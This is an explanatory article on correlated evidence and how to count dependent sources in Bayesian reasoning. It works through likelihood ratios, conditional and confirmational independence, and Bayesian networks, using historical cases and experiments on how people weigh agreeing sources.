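# Correlated Evidence and the Effective Number of Independent Sources

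## Evidence, likelihood ratios and the problem of agreeing sources

Correlated evidence comes from sources that have something in common besides the truth of what they report. Two newspapers may rely on one agency story, two thermometers may come from the same faulty batch, and two research groups may analyse the same dataset. When such sources agree, their agreement usually supports a claim less than agreement between unconnected sources would. In probability theory, this difference is often expressed as an effective number of sources, which is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. A source here is anything that gives a report bearing on a hypothesis, including witnesses, instruments, computer models and published studies.

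Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, introduce the difficulty with an example of two friends. Alex, who is no meteorologist, predicts a thunderstorm for tomorrow, and then Jessie does too. Jessie's agreement seems to strengthen the case, but by how much depends on whether the two reached their views separately or heard the same radio forecast. If they heard the same forecast but also had reasons of their own, the listener has to take those reasons into account without counting the forecast twice. Calculating how much Jessie's prediction adds takes a few tools from probability theory.

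### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose five studies test the same hypothesis. Before any of them appears, a reader gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which is the prior probability. The posterior probability is the one the reader gives it after seeing the reports. Each study gives a positive report, one in favour of the hypothesis, with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false.

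The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3/4, or 0.75.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For one positive report the ratio is 0.8/0.2, which is 4. In medical testing the same quantity is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way and so has no bearing on the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Only the ratio matters, not the size of the two probabilities. A study that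 gave positive reports with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would seldom give one, but when it did, the report would be exactly as strong. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down, among them Hartmann, in *Bayes Nets and Rationality*, so that support shows up as a number below 1.)

Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One positive report therefore raises the reader's odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5.

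The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real frequencies. A randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000 had a probability of about 0.0087 of dying that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, and learning that the person was at least 75 raises the probability of death to 0.082.

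Strong evidence can leave a hypothesis improbable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), calling a hypothesis confirmed can mean either that its probability is now high or that the evidence has raised it. A positive test for a very rare disease raises the probability of the disease but may still leave it low. Similarly, agreeing sources raise a claim's probability, but whether the claim ends up probable also depends on how probable it was beforehand.

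Likelihood ratios are useful here because people with different priors can often agree on them. A sceptic with a prior probability of 0.05 and a reader with a prior of 0.2 will both multiply their odds by 4 on hearing one positive report. The sceptic ends at about 0.17 and the reader at 0.5, but they agree on how strong the evidence was. Similarly, two people can discuss how much five agreeing studies should count without first settling how plausible the hypothesis was.

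The source of the 0.8 and the 0.2 is less clear. Researchers can measure both rates for a medical test by using it on patients whose condition they know. Hartmann notes that such rates are often unavailable for a witness, and the same is true of most scientific studies. The figures in the five-study example are invented to show how dependence among the studies changes the result when everything else stays the same.

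### Five agreeing studies and two extreme answers

Now let all five studies give positive reports. For any two reports, whatever their relation, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio of the first multiplied by the ratio of the second *given that the first has already come in*. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, and the vertical bar for "given":

P(E₁, E₂ | H) / P(E₁, E₂ | not-H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-H)]

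The first factor on the right is 4. The whole difficulty lies in the second, because it depends on how the studies are related.

At one extreme, the studies are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true, one report would not help predict the next. Each of the five reports then multiplies the odds by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The odds rise from 0.25 to 256, and the probability rises to 256/257, or about 0.996.

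At the other extreme, the second to fifth "studies" are copies of the first, perhaps the same result published under five titles. Given the first report, each of the others is certain to be positive whether the hypothesis is true or false. Every factor after the first is therefore 1/1, and the probability stays at 0.5. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, compares trying to check a remembered train time by calling up a mental picture of the timetable to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true.

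The steps between the two extremes are uneven, at least when measured in probability:

| Independent positive reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 0.941 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 0.996 |

The second independent report adds 0.3 to the probability and the fifth adds about 0.01, although they are equally good, which is a reason to measure support by the likelihood ratio rather than the rise in probability. Of the three classic families of measures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares, only the one based on the likelihood ratio gives a conditionally independent report the same strength regardless of earlier reports. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of ratios into addition, so in base 2 each report in the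 example contributes 2 units and five independent ones contribute 10.

The table also gives a rough idea of what an effective number of sources means. If the correct posterior probability given five overlapping studies were 0.8, the five would provide as much evidence as two independent studies.

A mistake in either direction is serious. Someone who treats five copies as five independent studies will assign hypotheses a probability of 0.996, expecting to be wrong once in 257 cases, but will be wrong half the time. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, treating five independent studies as copies, discards nearly all of the evidence.

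Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, used the assumption of independence to answer David Hume's argument that no number of witnesses could establish a miracle. In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, Babbage (1838) put the odds against a dead man's return to life, on Hume's own principles, at 200 billion to 1. He then imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and are "absolutely unknown to and unconnected with each other". Two such witnesses will both be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and six will all be wrong once in a trillion. Since a trillion is five times 200 billion, Babbage concluded that six such witnesses all being wrong would be less probable than the miracle.

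Bayes' rule gives much the same result. If each witness is right 99 times in 100 whether or not the miracle took place, each report has a likelihood ratio of 99, six of them have a combined ratio of about 940 billion, and the odds come out at nearly 5 to 1 in favour. But if all six had heard the story from one man and simply repeated it, the combined ratio would be 99 and the odds would remain about two billion to 1 against, even though the number of witnesses and their individual honesty were the same. Babbage's case depends on the witnesses being "unconnected", which he stipulated.

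### How to read a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which. Each node stands for one variable, such as whether it is raining, and an arrow runs from a "parent" variable to one that depends directly on it. No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. Each node has a table of probabilities. These are prior probabilities if the node has no parents; otherwise, the table gives a probability for each combination of its parents' values. Pilditch and colleagues use the stock example of a lawn that is wet or dry. Arrows run to "lawn" from "sprinkler" and from "rain", so the lawn's table covers the four combinations of sprinkler on or off and rain or no rain. No arrow joins the sprinkler and the rain, because the sprinkler runs on a timer. Leaving out an arrow is an assumption, just as including one is. The diagram implies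 that, once the values of a variable's parents are known, only variables further down the arrows from it can make any difference to its probability. Observing a common effect can link causes that were previously unrelated. For example, someone who finds the lawn wet and then learns that it rained has less reason to think that the sprinkler was on.

In the five-study example, the network for independent studies has an arrow from the hypothesis to each of the five reports. The hypothesis is each report's only parent, so the reports are independent of one another once we know whether the hypothesis is true. This network needs only eleven probabilities, one for the hypothesis and two for each report, whereas a full description of six yes-or-no variables needs 63. If the other four reports are copies of the first, one arrow runs from the hypothesis to the first report and four more run from that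 report to the copies, which are connected to the hypothesis only through the first report.

Drawing the network requires stating what the sources share, but the answer can still be wrong. The arrows and tables are assumptions about the situation, and the calculation only works out what follows from them. Pilditch and colleagues also note that the value of the exercise depends on how well the model fits the case.

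### Between the extremes

Most real groups of sources fit neither of these two diagrams. Pilditch and colleagues give a small example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a storm. The storm starts with a probability of 50%, and the weather forecast is right 80% of the time. Alex's prediction alone raises the probability to 68%, rather than 80%, because Alex relays the forecast imperfectly. Jessie's agreement raises it further, to 82% if Jessie relies on a separate forecast but only to 76% if both friends rely on the same one.

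Alex's report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Jessie's adds another factor of 2.1 if it comes from a separate forecast, and about 1.5 if it comes from the same one. A second report of the same forecast still has some value because it raises the probability that the forecast predicted a storm. But it doesn't reduce the chance that the forecast itself was wrong, so the probability of a storm will never exceed 80%, however many friends pass that forecast on.

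Five studies by different teams are likely to be in a similar position. They may share data, methods or assumptions without being copies of one another, and the right posterior probability then usually lies between 0.5 and 0.996. That range is too wide to be much help, since it runs from an even bet to near certainty.

One rule of thumb from the study of argumentation gives a conclusion supported by several independent arguments only the strength of the strongest one. Applied to the five studies, it would leave the probability at 0.5 even if they were fully independent. Pilditch and colleagues object that such a rule gives the same result for one witness alone as for that witness backed by thousands of others who are only slightly less reliable.

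The question comes up wherever people combine reports. A laboratory has to choose between a second reading from the same instrument and a first reading from a different one. A patient with two matching diagnoses may want to know whether both doctors looked at the same test results. Economic forecasters read the same official statistics, and scientists in one field tend to have similar training. Often there is no way to find a source unconnected to the others. A court has only the witnesses who were there, and current climate models have components in common. Discarding every connected source in such cases would leave very little evidence, so whoever is judging must keep these sources and decide how far to discount them.

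## Conditional independence given the hypothesis

To discount connected sources, one first needs to know what they would be worth without a discount. Reports count in full when they are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. For two reports, E₁ and E₂, this means that both of the following equations hold:

P(E₁, E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁, E₂ | not-H) = P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H)

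The first equation applies when the hypothesis is true, and the second when it is false. With more than two reports, their joint probability must equal the product of their separate probabilities. Checking pairs is not enough, because every pair among three reports can be independent even when the three together are not.

Either equation can hold without the other. In the earlier example, each of the five studies gives a positive report with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose two of them are independent when the hypothesis is true, but when it is false a common flaw makes both give positive reports 10% of the time instead of 4%. Two positive reports then have a joint likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.10, or 6.4, rather than 16.

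When both equations hold, the likelihood ratios multiply. The proof only needs the products put in place of the joint probabilities:

P(E₁, E₂ | H) / P(E₁, E₂ | not-H) = [P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)] / [P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H)] = LR₁ × LR₂

Here LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the separate reports. If the second report is positive, LR₂ is greater than 1, so the product is greater than LR₁ and the odds of the hypothesis go up. Each later positive report raises the odds in the same way.

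Stegenga and Menon (2017) give this proof in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* and note that the result is modest. It guarantees that a further positive report adds some support, but the amount may be tiny. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 satisfies the theorem but raises odds of 4 only to 4.04.

### Why accurate sources agree

Independent sources often agree because they respond to the same truth. With a prior probability of 0.2 for the hypothesis, the probability that any one study gives a positive report is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.5, so the probability that the second report is positive becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The whole increase from 0.32 to 0.5 comes from the first report's effect on the probability of the hypothesis. If the reader then learned that the hypothesis was true, the probability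 of a positive second report would be 0.8 whatever the first study had found.

The correlation between two conditionally independent reports equals the product of their correlations with the hypothesis, a fact Wheeler and Scheines use in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*. In the example, each report has a correlation of about 0.51 with the hypothesis, so the two reports have a correlation of about 0.26 with each other. Reports from imperfect sources of this kind always correlate less with each other than with the hypothesis.

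A high rate of agreement may therefore come from accuracy or from a common flaw, and the rate alone does not show which. Wheeler and Scheines illustrate this with a murder case in which two witnesses tell the police that Mrs White killed Dr Black. The police then learn that one witness was nowhere near the scene and was only repeating what the other had told her to say, so her statement adds no evidence even though it still matches.

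Evidence can also be a cause of the hypothesized event. In a longer version of the case, Black inherits a large sum, which helps cause the murder, and Miss Scarlett later testifies that White did it. Because the inheritance is connected to the testimony only through the murder, the two are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and the testimony adds support even if Scarlett is only slightly reliable. A newspaper story about Black's wealth adds none once the police know of the inheritance, however closely the story and the inheritance fit together.

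Independent sources can have some things in common. Two instruments may both depend on wave optics, for example, but Stegenga and Menon argue that sharing such a well-established assumption is harmless, because there is almost no chance that it is false and has caused errors in both instruments. Shared assumptions are dangerous when they could easily be wrong.

### What dependence does to the product

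The association factor measures how far two reports depart from independence. It is the probability of getting both reports divided by the product of their separate probabilities. A(H) is its value when the hypothesis is true, and A(not-H) is its value when the hypothesis is false. A factor of 1 means the reports are independent, a factor above 1 means they occur together more often than they would if independent, and a factor below 1 means they occur together less often.

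By definition, P(E₁, E₂ | H) equals P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H) × A(H), and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other gives an identity that needs no assumption of independence:

joint likelihood ratio = LR₁ × LR₂ × A(H) / A(not-H)

The combined ratio for agreement is larger than the product of the separate ratios if A(H) is larger than A(not-H), equal to the product if the two A values are equal, and smaller if A(H) is smaller. Only the relation between the two studies changes across the rows of the following table. Each study still reports positive at a rate of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false.

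| Relation between the two studies | Both positive if H is true | Both positive if H is false | A(H) | A(not-H) | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Errors tend to coincide | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Errors seldom coincide | 0.64 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.75 | 21.3 |
| Power cuts sometimes silence both | 0.768 | 0.048 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 16 |
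| One is a copy of the other | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 |

Conditional independence is thus sufficient for added support but not necessary. When errors tend to coincide, the reports are not conditionally independent, yet two positive reports still have a joint likelihood ratio of 6.4, compared with 4 for one. In general, the second report adds support as long as A(H)/A(not-H) is greater than 1/LR₂, which is one quarter here. If the second report is a copy of the first, A(H)/A(not-H) equals one quarter and the odds do not change. If it is less than one quarter, the second report lowers the odds, even though either report alone would raise them.

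For sources that are usually right, it matters most whether their false positives coincide, because A(not-H) can vary much more than A(H). If two reports are each positive 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true, both must be positive between 60% and 80% of the time, which keeps A(H) between about 0.94 and 1.25. If each is positive only 20% of the time when the hypothesis is false, A(not-H) can be anything from 0 to 5.

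A(H) can be large when the reports describe something rare. Suppose that one person in ten is left-handed, and that reliable investigators find that the burglar at each of two houses was left-handed. Let H be the hypothesis that the same person committed both burglaries. Neither finding alone is evidence for or against H, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the probability that both burglars were left-handed is 10% if one person did both and 1% if two unrelated people did, so the joint ratio is 10. All of this support comes from A(H), which is 10. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold uses a similar idea to explain what it means for a theory to unify phenomena. On his account, the theory makes facts that had seemed independent informative about one another.

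Wheeler and Scheines use a slightly different ratio, called focused correlation, which divides A(H) by the reports' overall association, measured without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. They prove that if each report supports the hypothesis and the focused correlation is above 1, then the reports together support it. They acknowledge that the reverse does not hold, and independent witnesses are a counterexample. For the two independent studies, A(H) is 1 and the overall association is 0.16/(0.32 × 0.32), or about 1.56, so the focused correlation is 0.64, yet the two reports together raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8.

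Focused correlation is more useful for comparisons. If someone has one report and is choosing between two equally strong candidates for a second, the pair with the higher focused correlation always gives more support on all six measures that Wheeler and Scheines examine. The ratio A(H)/A(not-H) puts the pairs in the same order and has a more convenient baseline, since a value of 1 means the reports count in full.

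### Fitelson's confirmational independence

Independent evidence can also be defined in terms of the support that reports give a hypothesis. *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) develops such an account, partly inspired by C. S. Peirce. Two reports are confirmationally independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not the other is already known.

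Whether two reports meet this definition can depend on how one measures support. The likelihood ratio gives each of the independent studies a strength of 4, but dividing the new probability of the hypothesis by the old one gives the first study a strength of 2.5 and the second only 1.6. Schupbach reports in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that Fitelson requires any good measure to treat conditionally independent reports as confirmationally independent too. Fitelson argues that natural constraints on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures.

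When support is measured by the likelihood ratio, the identity implies that the second report, given the first, has a strength of LR₂ × A(H)/A(not-H). This equals LR₂ exactly when the two association factors, A(H) and A(not-H), are equal, which is the condition for confirmational independence. Conditional independence is the special case in which both factors are 1.

In the power-cut row of the table, the two reports are dependent even given the hypothesis, but their likelihood ratios still multiply. Suppose that one time in six a power cut stops both laboratories from reporting, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Otherwise they work independently and give positive reports with probability 0.96 if the hypothesis is true and 0.24 if it is false. Each laboratory's overall rates are then 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. One positive report shows that the power was on, which makes a second more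 likely by the same factor whether the hypothesis is true or false. The combined ratio for two positive reports is therefore 16, as it would be if they were independent.

If two confirmationally independent reports each support a hypothesis, they support it more strongly together than either does alone, which is the same guarantee that made conditional independence attractive. Schupbach credits Fitelson with this result and notes that it holds for all of the most defensible and popular measures of support.

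### When a hypothesis can be false in several ways

Even when sources have never been in contact, their reports are often dependent given that the hypothesis is false. This is because a hypothesis can usually be false in several ways, and one report can show which of them is more likely.

A coin of unknown bias illustrates this. The hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If the hypothesis is false, the coin is equally likely to have tails on both sides or to land heads 40% of the time. Each toss is a report, and heads counts as positive. On the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 if it is false, the same rates as for the studies.

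Although the tosses do not influence one another, when the hypothesis is false the first head rules out the two-tailed coin and raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.2 to 0.4. The first head multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 4, but each later one multiplies them by only 0.8/0.4 = 2. Five heads in a row therefore have a joint likelihood ratio of 64, rather than the 1,024 they would have if each multiplied the odds by 4. Three independent studies reached the same ratio of 64 in the earlier example.

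For reports with the same error rates, the size of the effect has a simple formula. Let q be the probability of a positive report under each way the hypothesis could be false, and weight each possibility by its probability given that the hypothesis is false. If the reports are independent within each possibility, then

A(not-H) = 1 + (variance of q) / (mean of q)²

For the coin, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so A(not-H) is 2. The factor is exactly 1 only if every possibility makes a positive report equally likely. The condition also fails for reports of different kinds if the alternatives that make one report more likely also make the others more likely, because each positive report then raises the probability of the next. Schupbach objects to independence-based accounts of varied evidence partly on these grounds.

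If different alternatives mislead different sources, the effect reverses. Suppose that, of two equally likely alternatives, one study gives a false positive 30% of the time under the first and 10% under the second, and the other study's rates are swapped. Each study still has an average false-positive rate of 20%, but both are wrong only 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). This is the row of the table in which errors seldom coincide, with a joint ratio of 21.3.

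A true hypothesis can also cover several possibilities. "The coin favours heads" could mean that it lands heads 70% or 90% of the time. If these are equally likely, A(H) is 1 + 0.01/0.64, or about 1.016, a correction far too small to offset the doubling of A(not-H) in the coin example.

Composite alternatives weaken the evidence more when one of them closely imitates the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is now that the coin lands heads 80% of the time *because its maker hid lead under one face*. If this is false, there is a one-in-four chance that the coin has the same bias for some other reason and a three-in-four chance that it has two tails. The probability of heads on the first toss is again 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. But one head rules out the two-tailed coin, and further tosses cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The likelihood ratio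 therefore stays at 4 however many heads follow. From a prior of 0.2, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.5 and stays there, just as it did with copies of a single study.

Scientific hypotheses often combine two claims when the evidence tests only one. For example, a hypothesis may say that a drug works through a particular mechanism, while the trials test only whether the drug works. If the results have no bearing on the mechanism, no number of successful trials can make the hypothesis more probable than the claim about the mechanism was at the start. A hypothesis can therefore make each positive report more likely than the alternatives do on average and still not approach certainty. Positive reports will push a hypothesis towards certainty if the reports are independent under each alternative and the hypothesis makes each one more likely than *every* alternative does, by at least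 some fixed margin.

The remedy is to keep the alternatives separate. In the original coin example, each head doubles the odds of the 80% coin against the 40% coin, and the first head eliminates the two-tailed coin. The tosses are independent given each coin, so the ordinary multiplication rule works for each comparison. But the list of alternatives can become long, since ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 combinations. A list that omits a possibility can still give the wrong answer.

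Sometimes we must also hold fixed something other than the hypothesis. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence among people's opinions. Which one applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions, including any evidence everyone has seen. Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can usually tell whether their evidence is conditionally independent. Experimenters would need to know how their results depend on one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

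## How sources come to depend on one another

When two doctors give a patient the same diagnosis, they may have read the same test results or had the same training, or one may have told the other what to expect. Pilditch and colleagues separate these three causes in *The problem of dependency*. Each can make sources agree more often than independent sources would, but each has different implications for further reports.

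### Three structures behind one correlation

Each structure has a different set of arrows in a Bayesian network. In all of them, arrows run from the hypothesis to items of evidence and from the evidence to the reports. When sources share evidence, one item of evidence has arrows to several reports. When sources share a background or an instrument, an arrow also runs to each report from its source's reliability, and a common cause, such as training, has arrows to these reliabilities. When sources confer, an arrow runs directly from one report to another.

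Different structures can produce the same correlation between two reports, so the correlation alone is not enough to identify the structure. In the earlier storm example, where each friend relays the forecast correctly 80% of the time, one prediction of a storm raises its probability to 68%, and a second based on the same forecast raises it to 76%. The probabilities would be exactly the same if the friends made separate observations but used the same method of reading the sky, and that method had a 36% chance of being infallible and a 64% chance of being no better than a coin toss, though these figures are artificial. They would also be the same if Alex were right 68% of the time and told Jessie the prediction, and Jessie were then right about 76% of the time when Alex was right and 50% of the time when Alex was wrong.

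A third friend brings out the difference between a shared forecast and a shared method:

| Reports received | Separate forecasts | Same forecast | Same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One friend predicts a storm | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Two predict a storm | 82% | 76% | 76% |
| Three predict a storm | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| One predicts a storm, one predicts none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two predict a storm, one predicts none | 68% | 68% | 50% |

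Until the other friends report, it makes no difference what the friends share. If they all agree, friends who used the same forecast are still limited by its 80% accuracy, but friends who used the same method can bring the probability close to certainty, because their agreement is also evidence that the method works.

Disagreement has the opposite effect. If two friends contradict each other about the same forecast, their reports cancel out and a third friend's report keeps its full value. But if all three use the same method, one disagreement shows that the method is worthless, so the third report has no value either. If the method could be partly reliable, the disagreement would only reduce the listener's trust in it.

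### Two cases of a shared step

Laboratory methods can also share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside *Bacillus* bacteria. Fitz-James, who named it the mesosome in 1960, seemed to have varied evidence that it was an organelle. He preserved the bacteria with several techniques, saw mesosomes under both electron and light microscopes, and reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species, and research into their function continued into the 1970s.

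New ways of preserving bacteria helped persuade most scientists that the mesosome is an artefact. Stegenga and Menon point out that Fitz-James's lines of evidence shared a technique for preparing the samples. According to Rasmussen, whose history of the episode they cite, researchers used matching results as support and blamed conflicting ones on differences in experimental set-up.

A shared step can also weaken the evidence for a true hypothesis. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty investigated how dead bacteria of a virulent type could make live, harmless bacteria virulent when researchers injected both into mice. The substance responsible seemed likely to be the material of heredity. Most biologists expected it to be a protein, because proteins vary greatly and nucleic acids seemed too repetitive to carry hereditary information.

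Avery's team purified the substance and offered six lines of evidence that it was DNA. Its chemical composition was close to the theoretical values for DNA. Its ultraviolet absorption, its movement in an electric field and its molecular weight were characteristic of DNA. Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it, while an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.

Critics objected that all six results relied on the same purification. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and a trace of protein might have caused the transformation. The enzymes might have failed to destroy that protein, especially if nucleic acid covered it. In a network, the purity of the sample would have an arrow to each of the six results. Weighing the molecules again would have told biologists more about what the sample mostly contained, but not about whether a trace of something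 else caused the transformation. Biologists later accepted that genes are made of DNA. The shared purification was a reason to give the six results less weight, but it was not evidence against DNA.

### How doubt about a shared assumption limits the evidence

How much a shared assumption matters depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and let d be the probability that the shared assumption has failed in a way that makes every test positive. Then the probability that all the tests are positive is at least d, so their joint likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/d, however many tests there are.

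A 5% doubt limits the ratio to 20, and a 1% doubt limits it to 100. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.2 can reach at most 0.83 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. A doubt of one in a million limits the ratio to a million, which hardly matters in practice. This is why Stegenga and Menon leave a shared theory out of the network when it is practically certain.

The same doubt about a shared step matters more as tests accumulate. If six tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of 20%, all six will give a false positive about 6 times in 100,000. A 1% chance that a shared step has failed is small compared with the error rate of one test, but it is about 150 times the chance of six independent errors. Checking the shared step is then probably worth more than a seventh test.

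### When dependence makes reports more informative

When sources confer, one report can contain information from another. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can make the available reports more informative if some are missing or if they contradict each other. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives the example of two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, examining a plane crash that has a 50% chance of being sabotage. Working alone, each is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, Bailey's error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong.

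| Reports received | Bailey has read Campbell's report | Bailey has not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell's report is missing | 84% | 80% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |

Bailey's report is better evidence by itself because it draws on two investigations. Since Campbell is right 80% of the time, Bailey's overall error rate falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 16%.

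In the second row, Bailey has read Campbell's denial and rejected it. The probability of this pair of reports is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if there was sabotage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Conflicting reports from two independent, equally reliable investigators would cancel out. When both report sabotage, however, independent reports would be stronger evidence, because Bailey may have repeated Campbell's mistake.

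Both advantages depend on how much Bailey gains from reading a correct report. If Bailey's error rate fell to 15% instead of 10%, both would disappear. The 200 participants in the 2018 study gave median estimates of 15% for Bailey's error rate when Campbell is right and 36% when Campbell is wrong. Those figures would put the first two rows at about 81% and 52%, barely above the results for independent investigators.

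### How well people notice dependence

Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people give less weight to sources who have heard one another. Participants judged which of two urns was in use, one with 100 red balls and 20 blue, the other with the reverse. Several fictional friends each saw a ball from the chosen urn, hidden from the participant, and guessed which urn it was. In the independent condition, the friends sat behind separate doors. In the sequential condition, each heard the earlier guesses, so a later friend might follow the others despite seeing a ball of the other colour. The friends always agreed, and the participant then drew a ball that favoured the other urn. Under a Bayesian model, independent guesses should move people further than sequential ones, and the final ball should then move them back less.

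In the first experiment, 336 participants heard from three, five or seven friends and rated the two urns after each piece of evidence. They changed their ratings in the right direction, but by similar amounts whether the friends' guesses were independent or sequential. Their ratings fitted the model better for sequential guesses, which suggests that they gave independent guesses too little weight. A follow-up tested whether 195 people understood the set-up. Only 46% in the sequential condition described it correctly, compared with 79% in the independent condition, but even those who answered correctly treated the two kinds of guess alike.

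The second experiment, with 194 participants, added practice rounds, a bonus for accuracy and a scale based on odds. With five friends, the conditions still did not clearly differ. With seven, participants moved further on the sequential guesses, the opposite of what the model predicts. Xie and Hayes suggest that participants may have doubted that seven identical guesses were really independent.

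In the third experiment, 200 participants first read an explanation of both kinds of evidence and said which was stronger. Of these, 38.5% chose independent guesses, 36.5% chose sequential guesses, and 25% considered them equal. Everyone then did both versions of the task, with either three or five friends. With five friends, the people who had chosen independent guesses also gave them more weight, roughly as the model predicts, while the other two groups did not distinguish between the two kinds. With three friends, even the first group did not distinguish between them.

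Many people who preferred sequential guesses said that later friends had more information. That can be a good reason to trust one friend's guess, as Bailey's case shows, but it does not make several agreeing guesses stronger evidence than independent ones.

Experiments on the other structures give similar results. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019), in *Shared Evidence*, asked 196 people to judge whether a patient had a disease from technicians' reports on cell samples. Two positive reports should raise the probability from 50% to about 85% if they concern the same sample and 89% if they concern different ones. Participants' estimates did not reflect this difference, though it is small. When asked which sample a second technician should examine, 36% chose the one the first had already tested.

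*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) combined all three structures in a story about a warehouse fire. The 465 participants generally preferred to hear from an investigator who had not seen the first report, but hearing from such an investigator did not change their beliefs more. The design may partly explain this, since participants saw both investigators' reports and had to imagine having seen only one.

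Some people may recognise dependence without thinking it matters much. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) found that their 80 participants noticed dependence when asked about it but mostly failed to give dependent evidence less weight. Networks built from the participants' own probability estimates also showed no effect of dependence.

### Sources who talk to one another

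In all these experiments, people received each source's report directly. But reports often pass through other people first, and Pilditch and colleagues argue in *The problem of dependency* that Bayesian networks cannot determine how much weight the reports deserve in such cases. In their example, Alex and Jessie tell Danny about the weather, and we hear only from Danny. It should still matter whether Alex and Jessie relied on the same forecast.

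To include Danny in the network, we have to specify how Danny responds to the two friends. Pilditch and colleagues suppose that Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends do, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. Danny's prediction then raises the probability of a storm to 57%, whether or not the friends used the same forecast. They conclude that the network can reflect the dependence only if we build it into Danny's probabilities.

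That conclusion is too strong because the result depends on the numbers they chose. Each friend who predicts a storm raises the chance that Danny will predict one by 20 percentage points, so only the average number of such friends matters. If Danny instead predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would raise the probability of a storm to 82% with separate forecasts and 76% with a shared one.

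Their other argument does not depend on these numbers. Danny's probabilities describe what Danny does, as seen by an outside observer, not what Danny believes or ought to conclude. Working out how Danny should weigh the friends' reports would require Danny to be both an observer and a node in the network. We could calculate the ideal response separately and put it into the network, but then we would be modelling an ideal Danny, not the person whose report we heard. If we know how Danny actually responds, we can still use the network to calculate how strong the report is as evidence. In a large social network, we would need to know this about everyone who passed the information on.

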